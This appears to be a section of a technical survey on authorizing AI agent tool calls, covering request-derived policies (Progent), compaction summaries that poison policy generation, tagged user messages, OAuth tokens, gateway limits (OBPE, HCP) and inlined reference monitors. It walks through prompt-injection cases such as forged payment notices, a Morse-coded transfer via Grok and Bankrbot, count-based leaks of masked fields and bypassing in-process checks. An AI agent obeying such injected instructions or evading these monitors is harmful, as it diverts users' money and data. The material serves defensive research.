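The most direct way to give a gateway the missing context is to send it the user's request. If the request is "summarize last month's spending", the gateway could refuse every payment without tracing what influenced the model. But a gateway checks tool names and arguments, so a person or program must translate the request into rules about those. One such translation is a request-derived policy, a set of permitted calls that software generates from the request before the agent acts on it.

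### From a request to a list of permitted calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that works like this:

1. A language model, the policy generator, reads the user's request and the list of available tools. The agent hasn't opened any documents yet, so an attacker has had no chance to influence the generator.
2. The generator writes rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments.
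3. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. No language model takes part in this check.

If the user typed the account number and the amount, the generator could write the following rule, in Progent's notation:

```
allow send_payment when { account == "40-21-77 58213346"
                          and amount == "1250.00" }
```

For the spending summary, the policy would allow the tools that read documents but have no rule for `send_payment`, so the payment demanded in the letter would fail. The invoice is harder because "pay the printer's invoice" doesn't contain an account number. The initial policy for that request can let the agent find and open the invoice, but it can't yet specify the payee.

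Progent handles such tasks by updating the policy as the agent works. After a tool returns a result, a language model can propose a new policy. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If not, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise, the update needs approval, either from a person or through settings chosen beforehand. A rule allowing payment to the account on the invoice would need approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6 percent of updates needed approval.

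With GPT-4o as both agent and generator, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. Shi and colleagues had the software approve every policy expansion in this test, to simulate a careless user. Without updates, the initial policy reduced the rate to 2.5 percent, so most of the protection came from the user's request. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

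Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. When it runs as a proxy, it handles both the model traffic, which contains the user's request, and the MCP traffic, which contains the tool calls, but it can't check tools built into the harness. It can also check those tools if it runs as a library, but then it runs inside the harness process.

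A gateway can't rely on a purpose that the agent attaches to each call, such as "paying the printer's invoice, as requested", though this would be simpler, because the agent is the party it is checking. A model that obeys the letter could attach the same purpose to the payment demanded in it. The draft specification *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) prohibits the service that issues tokens from using data an agent reports about itself for any field that influences authorization.

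### When a summary takes the place of the request

Progent's own integrations generate the initial policy once per session, but people often give an agent several tasks in one session. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, tested how this affects later tasks in 60 sessions of two tasks each, without attacks or compaction. The agent completed the second task in 7 sessions (12 percent) when the policy was frozen at the first request, and in 41 (68 percent) when each request got a new policy. Their other experiments therefore used a new policy for each request.

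To do this, the generator has to find the latest request. It reads the most recent message labelled "user", a position that Fei and colleagues call the request slot. After compaction, that message may not be from the user. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever compaction discards does not reach the model later in the session, so the harness has to put the summary in the conversation. Both Claude Code and Codex insert it as a user message.

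Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex with local compaction. In every one, a model-written summary filled the slot meant for the user's request. The code of eight other harnesses also inserts summaries as user messages.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction record containing an instruction to pay the attacker, and tries to obey it. Progent blocks the transfer because the user's question doesn't call for one. Then the session compacts, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. The policy generator treats the summary as the user's request and writes a policy that allows one transfer, to the attacker's account. Progent enforces this policy correctly, so it allows the transfer.

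To test whether the summary's position caused this, Fei and colleagues supplied the same summaries either in the request slot or as a tool result. In the request slot, the summary led to a policy that named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs. As a tool result, it changed none of the 28 policies.

A summary that leaves out the attacker's account can still be dangerous. Fei and colleagues examined 410 banking policies generated from such summaries. None named the account, but 78 allowed a transfer to it because they set no condition on the recipient. The researchers also ran the agent under policies of this kind from banking and office tasks. It reread the poisoned document and carried out the attacker's call in 26 of 80 runs.

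### A payee the user had already stated

GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, wrote most of the summaries in those experiments. Newer models are better at recognizing injected instructions. Of the summaries that GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrote, 220 kept the attacker's account or address. All but one of these marked it as suspicious, and the resulting policies rarely allowed the attacker's call.

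But an attacker doesn't have to write an instruction. Fei and colleagues used the same two models to write summaries in the following test:

1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, states a different account number as plain information.
3. The session compacts.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

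The user has already stated the correct account, so the generator should have all the information it needs. The table shows how many policies allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

| Text the generator read | GPT-4o as generator | GPT-5.5 as generator |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
| The user's own messages | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The summaries listed both accounts, usually without marking the attacker's as doubtful. The policies GPT-5.5 generated from the user's own messages always allowed payment to the landlord's real account, so its zero result didn't come from refusing everything. Fei and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 mini as the agent under policies generated from summaries, and it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

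They repeated a version of this attack in live Claude Code sessions. They generated policies offline from Claude Code's summaries, and these policies allowed the redirected payment in four of five sessions. The result therefore applies to an authorizer that someone might add to Claude Code, not to its existing safeguards.

### How well can text alone separate genuine records from forged ones?

A better summarizer might seem to be the solution, but Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any authorizer that reads text without a record of who wrote it. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that the authorizer accepts the account number in a record when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then:

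```
p_L − p_A  ≤  TV(P_L, P_A)
```

`P_L` and `P_A` are the probability distributions of everything the authorizer reads in the two cases. `TV` is the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The proof uses the fact that the authorizer's probability of accepting the account number depends only on the text. Averaging that probability over the two distributions gives *p*<sub>L</sub> and *p*<sub>A</sub>. Since the probability is always between 0 and 1, these averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions.

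Suppose genuine and forged rent notices are alike except that 90 percent of the genuine ones and 80 percent of the forged ones carry a reference number, so the distance is 0.1. An authorizer that accepts only notices with a reference number accepts 90 percent of the genuine ones and 80 percent of the forged ones. By the theorem, no authorizer that reads only the text can accept a smaller share of the forged notices while still accepting 90 percent of the genuine ones. If the attacker starts putting reference numbers on 90 percent of forged notices, the distance falls to zero and any such authorizer must accept both kinds equally often.

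This extends the earlier test from histories that look the same to histories that look similar. It also helps explain the experiments. A summarizer can recognize an instruction addressed to an AI model because it looks unlike an ordinary bank record, but a notice with an account number looks like any other notice. An authorizer needs evidence of who wrote the text to do better than the theorem allows, and a compaction summary usually removes that evidence.

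### Authenticating the user's messages

Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the policy generator different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the generator reads only the user's original messages, which reach it through a gate:

1. When a message arrives from the user, the harness computes a tag from the text, the session, the message's number and a secret key. Anyone without the key can't produce a valid tag for different text.
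2. At compaction, a trusted component copies all the tagged messages word for word and adds a second tag covering the whole list in order.
3. Before the generator runs, the gate checks every tag and confirms that the list contains as many messages as the harness has tagged. If any check fails, the gate passes on nothing and the agent gets an empty policy, which allows no calls.

The tag on each message stops an attacker from inserting a forged user message, and the tag on the list stops them from repeating or reordering genuine ones. Without the completeness check, an attacker who could influence which messages reached the gate could leave out the latest one, such as "cancel that payment".

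Operators can also have the harness tag the output of tools they trust. But if a trusted tool returns a document that somebody else wrote, the harness must leave that text untagged.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate on 40 AgentDojo runs that continued after a compaction. The table compares some of the arrangements they tried.

| Policy generated from | Agent reads | Policies naming the attacker's account or address | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
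|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages through the gate | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, without compaction | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that succeeded with the gate also succeeded without compaction, so compaction didn't cause it. On this benchmark, relabelling the summary as a tool result worked almost as well as the gate, but the rent test shows the weakness of relabelling. "Pay this month's rent" doesn't contain the landlord's account number, so every policy generated from that message alone didn't restrict the recipient. The gate also supplies the earlier message in which the user gave that number.

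Fei and colleagues then tried eight ways of tampering with the stored messages, each on 76 transcripts. In all 608 trials, the gate forwarded either exactly what the user had written or nothing. They also tested a simpler filter that keeps every user message not marked as a summary. It worked as well as the gate while the messages stayed inside one process, but when a record passed through a file the agent could edit, it accepted messages the attacker had replayed or spliced in.

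The checks took at most 0.4 milliseconds per request. Fei and colleagues ran the gate only on replayed benchmark sessions, so its performance in a production harness is still unknown.

### When the user defers to a document

The gate can supply an account number only if the user wrote it. If the user says "do what the notice asks", the number is in the notice. The user's authenticated messages are the same whether the notice is genuine or forged, so the theorem still applies to the notice.

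Fei and colleagues tested this version of the request too. With GPT-4o as the generator, the policies admitted the attacker's account in 312 of 320 cases when derived from the summary, and in none of 80 when derived from the user's own words. But in the second case the generator never received the notice, so it would have been just as unlikely to allow payment to a genuine new account.

Letting Progent update its policy from the notice would allow the genuine payment, but it would also let the attacker influence the policy. Even before compaction, when the user had asked only what the notice said, updates applied without confirmation added a payment to the attacker's account in 8 of 80 sessions.

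The printer's invoice has the same problem. To allow the payment safely, the system needs evidence that the invoice came from the printer, such as a signature on the document or on the output of the tool that fetched it. Otherwise the user has to confirm the account number.

### The harness still has to identify the user

The tag on a message proves that the harness accepted the text as the user's, not that the user wrote it. Fei and colleagues assume that the harness correctly identifies the source of every message when it arrives. If the harness tags the printer's letter as a user message, the tag will be valid and the gate will pass the letter to the policy generator.

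Even an uncompromised harness can mistakenly tag text as the user's, because "user" often means only "input to this model". Claude Code loads a project's instruction file as a user message, and an agent may be able to edit that file. It also starts a sub-agent with a user message written by the parent agent. The code that issues tags therefore has to identify the channel a message came through instead of relying on its role label. Fei and colleagues count text that a user pastes into the chat as the user's own, so a pasted letter would be tagged too.

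The secret keys also have to stay out of the agent's reach. Fei and colleagues keep them in the harness process. If the agent can run programs on the same machine, they recommend isolating the tagging code and the gate, for example in a sandbox. The mediator then has to trust only a small component of the harness, which fits Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small. If the agent could take over that component, the strong semantic gap would return.

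The completeness check also reduces privacy, because the generator must receive every message the user has typed in the session, including those unrelated to the current task. A company could limit this exposure by running the generator near the harness and sending the gateway only the finished policy. The gateway would then have to trust the generator as well as the tagging code.

### Carrying authorization in a token

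Access token standards are another way to send some of this context. The usual one, OAuth, lets an application act on a user's account with a token from an authorization server. An ordinary token carries only a broad permission such as "make payments", so it doesn't distinguish the three payments.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a way to request something narrower. The application adds a field called `authorization_details`, which can describe a single payment. Here is a shortened version of their example:

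```json
{"type": "payment_initiation",
 "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "123.50"},
 "creditorName": "Merchant A",
 "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02100100109307118603"}}
```

The authorization server uses these details to ask the user for consent. It then makes the approved details available to the bank, for example in a signed token, and the bank can refuse a payment that doesn't match them.

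When an agent requests a payment, the user's approval doesn't have to pass through the conversation. In the spending summary case, the user would receive an unexpected request to approve a payment to the printer and could refuse it. Neither the bank nor a gateway would need a transcript or have to trust the harness to report what the user said. But the user has to approve each payment and read the details carefully, and an agent that controls the user's browser might be able to approve its own request.

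The application writes the details, so they don't show where the account number came from. In the invoice case, the user would see the number but would still have to compare it with the invoice. The details can also pass through the user's browser on their way to the authorization server, so Lodderstedt and colleagues require applications to protect them, for example with a signature, if tampering is a concern. A signature shows that nobody changed the application's request, but it doesn't show whether the request matches what the user asked the agent to do.

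Each service defines its own types of detail, and there is no standard way to tell which of two requests allows more. Progent's solver can make that comparison because all of Progent's policies use one language. The standard also doesn't define how an application finds out which details a service expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way to publish that information.

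### Recording which agents handled a request

A request often passes through several services inside a company, and later services may need to know who started it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes tokens that carry the user's identity, the software's identity and the authorization context from one service to the next within a trusted domain. The OAuth working group plans to submit the draft for the next stage of approval in December 2026.

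Raut proposes an extension for agents. Suppose an outside assistant calls a company on a user's behalf, and the company's billing agent takes over the task:

1. The company's entry point sends the assistant's access token to a token service.
2. The token service issues a short-lived, signed transaction token. A field called `sub` identifies the user, and `act` identifies the assistant.
3. The billing agent requests a replacement token before calling another service. The token service keeps `sub` and `act` unchanged, records the billing agent as the current actor, and raises the count of agents from one to two. It can narrow the permissions but not widen them.

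This gives a mediator a record of the chain of agents, which it would otherwise have to infer. The record can be incomplete, because an agent that forwards its token without requesting a replacement doesn't appear in it.

A token can also contain the transaction's parameters, which in Raut's example describe an order to buy 100 shares of a particular stock. A company may add other fields, such as a fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions. But the extension defines no field for the user's request or for the source of an argument.

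The table lists what a valid signature establishes about these tokens and what it leaves open, assuming an honest issuer and a secure signing key.

| Information in the token | What the signature establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The user and the agent | The issuer recorded this agent as acting for this user. | Whether the agent is following the user's request or an injected instruction |
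| The account and amount the user approved | The issuer recorded approval of these details, and nobody has changed them since. | Whether the user read them, and where the account number came from |
| The parameters of a transaction | Nobody has changed them since the issuer signed the token. | Whether they match what the user asked for |
| The number of agents | At least this many agents handled the request. | What each agent read or was told |

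Raut's extension is an individual proposal that the OAuth working group hasn't adopted. The design is still changing. An April 2026 version used the fields `actor` and `principal` for the agent and the user, and Raut replaced them in May.

A company could add the user's request to a transaction token as a separate field. The token service would still need to get the request from a source other than the agent's own account. It could use the tagged messages that Fei and colleagues propose, but the token would then be only as reliable as the harness code that tagged them.

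## What can a tool gateway enforce without the agent's context?

Some harms depend only on what an agent does. If no payment may exceed 500, a gateway can refuse a payment of 1,250 even if it has no record of whether the instruction came from the user, an invoice or a letter. Such a rule applies regardless of what led to the action, even if it was an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two large losses. In one, an attacker hid a transfer instruction in Morse code and had the chatbot Grok decode it and pass it to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. In the other, an agent called Lobstar Wilde reportedly sent tokens worth about $450,000 by mistake to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A suitable limit on the amount or the recipient could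 have stopped both transfers.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a similar rule that lets only the user John use a refund tool, and only for refunds of up to $500. To enforce it, the gateway needs only the authenticated user's name and the amount in the call. The sample code tests whether the amount is below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the English version allows. But a reviewer can find this mistake by reading one line of the code.

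*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a check called ScopeGate, which refuses a call unless the tool is on a list, each restricted argument has an approved value, and any payment is a finite number between zero and a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that prevents repeats. An early version allowed an amount of `NaN` ("not a number") because `NaN` is never greater than the ceiling.

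After fixing this, Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared attacks, and a model that adapted to refusals made 29 more unauthorized attempts. ScopeGate refused them all. The tests ran inside the application, but the same code could run at a gateway. ScopeGate's lists must come from the operator, not a model, because an injection that changed the call could also change a list the model supplied.

None of these rules works if the agent can reach the tool by another route. The MCP proxy design in *Mandato* (2026) prevents this by having the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy.

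### How Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement works

A gateway can also change a request or its result. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which changes both. "Out-of-band" means the agent cannot access the channel that carries the rules. All four researchers work at Redpanda, which sells a version of the system (Redpanda, *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore*, 2026).

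OBPE addresses a common mismatch. An agent that sorts bug reports for one project may run on a credential that opens every project, so the database accepts requests that have nothing to do with the agent's job. OBPE narrows that access as follows:

1. The platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's registered identity to each call, outside the arguments the model writes. The agent therefore can't pose as another agent with wider permissions.
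2. A connector, written for each service, translates the call into typed objects: an agent, an action, a resource, and the records and fields involved.
3. The gateway decides whether to permit, hold or deny the call. Only the policy of the data's owner can permit it. A second policy, for the particular agent, can narrow that permission but never widen it.
4. The gateway shapes a permitted request, for example by adding a condition to a search or removing a field from an update. It then sends the request with a credential that the agent never receives.
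5. The gateway removes forbidden records and fields from the response and masks sensitive text. Only then does the result reach the model.

Suppose an agent asks for 500 bug reports. The owner's policy permits three fields, and the agent's policy permits a different three, only its own team's reports, and at most 100 at a time. The gateway combines them like this:

```
condition = (agent's search) AND (report belongs to the team)
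limit     = min(500, 100) = 100
fields    = {summary, status, assignee} ∩ {summary, status, notes}
          = {summary, status}
```

The gateway can apply these restrictions in any order and get the same result, because it combines them using AND, minimum and intersection. Adding another restriction can only shrink the result. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties for the whole policy, assuming among other things that the connector is correct and that every call passes through the gateway. Masking sensitive text is an exception. The gateway applies the masks in a fixed order, but there is no proof that they catch every secret.

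If the gateway holds a call, it sends nothing to the service and returns only a pending status to the agent. In one sample policy, a change to a top-priority bug report waits up to an hour for the on-call engineer. The engineer decides through a channel the agent can't read or forge, and approval should release exactly the call the gateway stored.

The connector relies on someone to describe the structure of tool results by hand and keep that description current, much as early introspection tools did for kernel memory. MCP tools often don't declare this structure themselves. Millstone and colleagues cite a count of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers, of which only 234 described their output. According to Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies* (2026), a masking rule in its product blocks the call by default if it can't find its field. If a service renames the field, the tool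 stops working instead of leaking the data.

OBPE doesn't need to receive the user's task because its rules describe the agent's job. This suits an agent that always does the same work. A general assistant needs much broader permissions, and the gateway can't determine which of them the current task requires.

### How well OBPE worked in tests

Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials covering 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira, which tracks software tasks, and ServiceNow, which handles workplace requests. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In the main comparison, agents received six data-handling rules in the prompt and ran with or without OBPE.

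A trial counted as a trace failure if the logs showed protected data reaching the model, an exact protected value in the answer, or a forbidden change in the service. Language models judged whether the agent had done the requested work. "Safe and useful" means the agent completed the allowed work without a trace failure or any other disclosure the judge noticed.

| Outcome, share of trials | No data rules | Rules in the prompt | Same prompt with OBPE |
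|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made agents more discreet in their answers but barely reduced how much data they read. A second model that reviewed answers had the same weakness, because it acted only after the tools had returned their data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, trials using this reviewer had a trace failure rate of 58.6 percent.

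Many tasks were variants of one scenario. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 27.7 to 54.9). It raised safe and useful completion by 21.8 points according to the main judge and by 19.1 points according to a second judge.

The fall in fulfilled tasks from 79.1 to 60.9 percent was partly intentional. Twelve of the 71 tasks involved a request that the policy denied or held. No agent fulfilled any of these 12 under OBPE, which could account for most of the fall. Agents fulfilled 71.7 percent of the 54 tasks where the gateway had to change the request or result.

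With only controls that allow or refuse calls and filter records, 46.7 percent of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 trials were free of trace failures. Also removing fields raised the share to 69.4 percent. Masking whole fields and restricting updates raised it further to 88.6 percent, and masking patterns within text raised it to 100 percent.

These results are strong evidence that a gateway can enforce such rules, but weaker evidence about everyday use. The same researchers designed the tasks and the policies, and only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, which is too few to estimate how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work. The trials also didn't test rules that depend on earlier calls, such as a cumulative limit, although Redpanda has implemented such rules in its production system. The released prototype can hold a call but can't forward it after approval.

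### Leaks through permitted answers

In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that the gateway had withheld. The agent worked it out from the person's name and the organization's usual address format, both of which it was allowed to read.

In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden email field and reported two matches for "@partner", one for "yara" and one for "singh". The gateway had masked the addresses in the results, but the service still searched the real ones, so each count revealed a little about the hidden values. The logs recorded no failure because no protected value had passed through the gateway.

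Removing a field guarantees only that its value is absent from one response. By Schneider's argument, a monitor that watches a single run can't guarantee that nothing reveals the value. Possible defences against the counting trick, none of which Millstone and colleagues tested, include rounding the counts, refusing searches that match very few records, and limiting the number of searches.

### The same rules in a central runtime and a gateway

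A company might wonder whether it needs a new system for running agents or can add the rules to an ordinary gateway. Liu compared the two. The first was HCP, a central runtime that manages tasks, permissions and data. The second was a separately written gateway and service without HCP's code. Both enforced eight invariants, which are conditions that must always hold:

1. A tool's description can't grant permission.
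2. Approval can't replace a missing permission.
3. The check applies to the resource that the tool will actually access, whatever the caller claims.
4. Permissions belong to a particular caller, who may be a delegate.
5. Each permission has a limited scope and can expire or be revoked.
6. Explicit transfers of managed data must satisfy the rules of both source and destination.
7. Each refusal leaves a record tied to that attempt.
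8. The protocol details must be valid, and an approval works only once.

Both systems blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. A weaker setup, with approval prompts and scanners but no full permission check, allowed 11 violations when the operator approved every prompt. When the operator declined every prompt, three violations still succeeded and only 14 workflows finished.

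The agreement is unsurprising because Liu built both systems to the same specification and gave them the same permissions and labels. But it shows that none of the eight rules requires a central runtime. On a real MCP server, the gateway's checks added at most 0.1 milliseconds to the median time for a file copy.

Liu also tested both systems with live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. Without either system, DeepSeek's model carried out the attacker's goal in four sessions, with actions that included transferring money and sending a phishing message. The gateway received seven of the attacker's calls and HCP received three, and each system blocked all the calls it received. OpenAI's model never attempted an attack, so its sessions tested only how the systems affected ordinary work.

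The permissions in this test came from the benchmark's own solution to each task. They let the agent read anything, but make only the changes that the solution made. The gateway never read the user's request, but the permissions effectively gave it the right answer. The test is good evidence that a gateway can enforce precise permissions, but not that a company could write them in advance.

Even with these permissions, in 13 sessions the agent failed a task that it had completed in the matching session without the controls. In a follow-up with three other models and no attack, agents completed 68 of 69 tasks without controls, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. Liu examined 241 blocked changes from both studies. The call differed in substance from the benchmark's solution in 219 of them and was clearly equivalent to it in only one. More flexible matching of dates or names would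 not have allowed any of them.

### Secrets sent to permitted destinations

Like the gateway, HCP can't detect a secret that an agent sends as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination. Liu tested this limit and two possible remedies on real MCP servers. The first remedy is a session rule that blocks further writes and sends once the agent has read a secret. The second uses sealed handles, which are references that a tool returns in place of secrets. The agent can pass a handle to another tool but can't read the secret behind it.

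| What the agent tries to do | Permission check on each call | Session rule | Sealed handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file without permission | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy a secret to a permitted file or web address that shouldn't receive it | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy a secret to a private file that may hold it | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
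| Send a secret whose text it already has | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |

The session rule works without a record of where text came from, but it blocks harmless work. Sealed handles avoid most of this unnecessary blocking, much as FIDES does by hiding text in variables. But in a separate test, the handles prevented the agent from showing a secret to a user who was entitled to read it.

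### Coarser rules for the payment

The gateway can't determine whether a given text contains the secret, so the session rule checks whether the agent has read a secret instead. "Pay only what the user asked you to pay" can likewise be replaced with rules that the gateway can check. Each rule below treats the typed account, the invoice and the spending summary alike. The rules differ in how much harm they let the printer's letter do and how much legitimate work they prevent.

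| Gateway rule | The payment of 1,250 to the printer | Worst result of the letter | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | Refused | No payment | All payments by the agent |
| Approved payees only, including the printer | Allowed | Unrequested payments to approved payees | First payments to new payees |
| Approved payees only, up to 1,000 a day | Refused | Up to 1,000 a day to approved payees | New payees and larger bills |
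| Only unpaid bills in the company's accounts | Allowed if the bill is there | An unrequested payment of a genuine bill | Payment of bills nobody has entered |
| A person approves each payment outside the chat | Held | No payment unless the person approves it | Time spent on every payment |

Only the ban on payments, a stricter policy in Schneider's sense, guarantees the original rule by itself. A list of approved payees is a different policy, because it allows the letter's payment and blocks a payment the user requested to a new payee. It does keep an attacker from sending the money to an account that isn't on the list.

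*aiAuthZ* reports a test of such a list on 20 combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo. Without attacks, the list lowered task completion from 100 to 80 percent for both models tested, because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. One of the models had resisted every attack without the list, so the list only reduced the number of tasks that model completed.

*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, also refuses payments to unknown payees in the AgentDojo banking tasks. Attackers failed in all 572 combinations of task and attack, but payments diverted to known payees still passed. NOMOS has a check for whether the user requested a payment, but it counts any payment to a known payee as requested.

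The gateway also needs to limit the daily total, because a limit of $500 per payment still allows 100 payments that add up to $50,000. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment authorization, the loosest policy allows up to $50,000 to any recipient, so by design it permits a transfer to an attacker within that limit.

Holding each payment for approval lets someone who knows what the user wanted decide. Both Mandato and OBPE can hold calls, but Millstone and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading them.

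A company could also divide the work between two agents, one that reads documents and one that pays bills, and have the gateway refuse every payment from the reading agent. If the user assigned the spending summary to the reading agent, the gateway would refuse the payment demanded in the letter, while the paying agent could still pay the printer's invoice. The platform would attach the user's choice of agent to every call, which would give the gateway some information about the task. However, the user would have to pick the right agent each time, and the paying agent could still obey a letter that it opened while looking for the invoice.

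Fixed limits can also make agents with more varied work less successful and more expensive to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents on 89 terminal tasks, with limits in the operating system and a network proxy. The strictest setting allowed only listed network destinations, made most files read-only and removed administrator privileges. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent. These losses are slightly overstated, because some of the benchmark's tests rejected valid solutions.

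Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under those limits. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when a command failed. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, and few agents stopped early. Redpanda's gateway avoids some of this trial and error by adding its argument limits to the tool's published description, so the model receives them before it makes a call.

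## Can a monitor inside the harness and one outside it be combined?

Fixed limits at a gateway can't distinguish the payment demanded in the printer's letter from the payment of the printer's invoice. A check inside the harness could use the conversation to distinguish them, but an agent that can alter the harness can alter the check too. A combined design would make the decision where the conversation is available and enforce it where the agent can't interfere.

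### Checks written into the program

Researchers faced the same choice with ordinary programs in the 1990s. In *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, Erlingsson and Schneider (1999) describe two drawbacks of keeping a monitor in separate memory from the program it checks. Switching to the monitor and back takes time, and the separation limits which events a policy can cover, because the monitor runs only when something transfers control to it. System calls transfer control automatically, but a browser might need a rule about how helper programs use the browser's own resources. If that use involves no system call, an outside monitor doesn't run.

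Their alternative was to put the monitor into the program itself, which is now called an inlined reference monitor. Their tool, SASI, takes a compiled program, inserts checking code before every instruction, and then removes the checks that can't matter at that point. For Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file, the result looks roughly like this:

```
state = FILE_READ              # inserted
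read(file)
...
if state == FILE_READ: halt    # inserted
send(message)
```

SASI has to prevent a hostile program from changing `state`, jumping past the check, or loading new code that contains no checks. In Java, the language's type safety stops the program from accessing `state` or jumping into the middle of the inserted code. The policy must also forbid loading new classes and using reflection, which lets a program examine and manipulate its own parts as it runs. For Intel processors, SASI adds checks that confine the program's writes and jumps to permitted addresses.

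The Intel version of SASI had about 5,000 lines of code, so Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small was achievable, though the Intel version also relied on the compiler to produce code in a predictable form. In three tests, programs took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long to run. The Java version added no measurable overhead compared with Java's built-in security checks.

A semantic gap remained even with the monitor inside the program. Intel machine code doesn't mark function calls, so policy authors had to recognize them from typical sequences of instructions, which Erlingsson and Schneider found awkward and error-prone. Compiled Java keeps class and method names, and the two researchers concluded that a monitor should work on code that exposes such information in an easily checked form. An agent harness has a similar weakness if it keeps every message but doesn't record where a value such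 as an account number came from.

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2005), in *Composing Security Policies with Polymer*, built a more flexible system for Java. A Polymer policy runs before each security-relevant method call and receives the call's parameters and the object that made it. It returns one of six suggestions:

- The call is irrelevant to this policy.
- The call is allowed.
- Run some other code first, then consider the call again.
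- Skip the call and give the program a substitute result.
- Refuse the call with an error that the program can handle.
- Halt the program.

These are only suggestions because a larger policy can combine several smaller ones and choose which to follow.

Bauer and colleagues tested Polymer on Pooka, an email program of about 50,000 lines, without reading or changing its source code. Their policy had about 1,800 lines. One rule opened a window asking the user to confirm the recipients of each outgoing message, so that a malicious email program couldn't send mail without the user's knowledge. Other rules restricted class loading, reflection and system calls. As in SASI, type safety protected the monitor's code and data from the program.

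### What protects a check inside a harness

SASI and Polymer protect their monitors by restricting what the surrounding program can do. Agent software often lacks this protection. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, reviewed existing systems and found several whose checks share a process with the code they are supposed to restrict:

- Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks tool calls against written policies, but its policy engine is a library in the agent's own process. Code with access to that process could change the policy, skip the check or call the tool directly.
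- SmythOS SRE puts permission checks around services such as storage. Code that reaches the underlying service object can bypass them.
- AIOS runs the agents submitted to it in the same process as its own "kernel", so they can bypass the interface that is supposed to separate them.

A prompt injection can exploit this only if it can run code inside the process, which a plugin or tool loaded as a library could make possible. Zou and colleagues reviewed public documentation and source code to compare these systems with their own design, but didn't attack any of them. Microsoft presents its toolkit as application-level governance and doesn't claim that it provides isolation.

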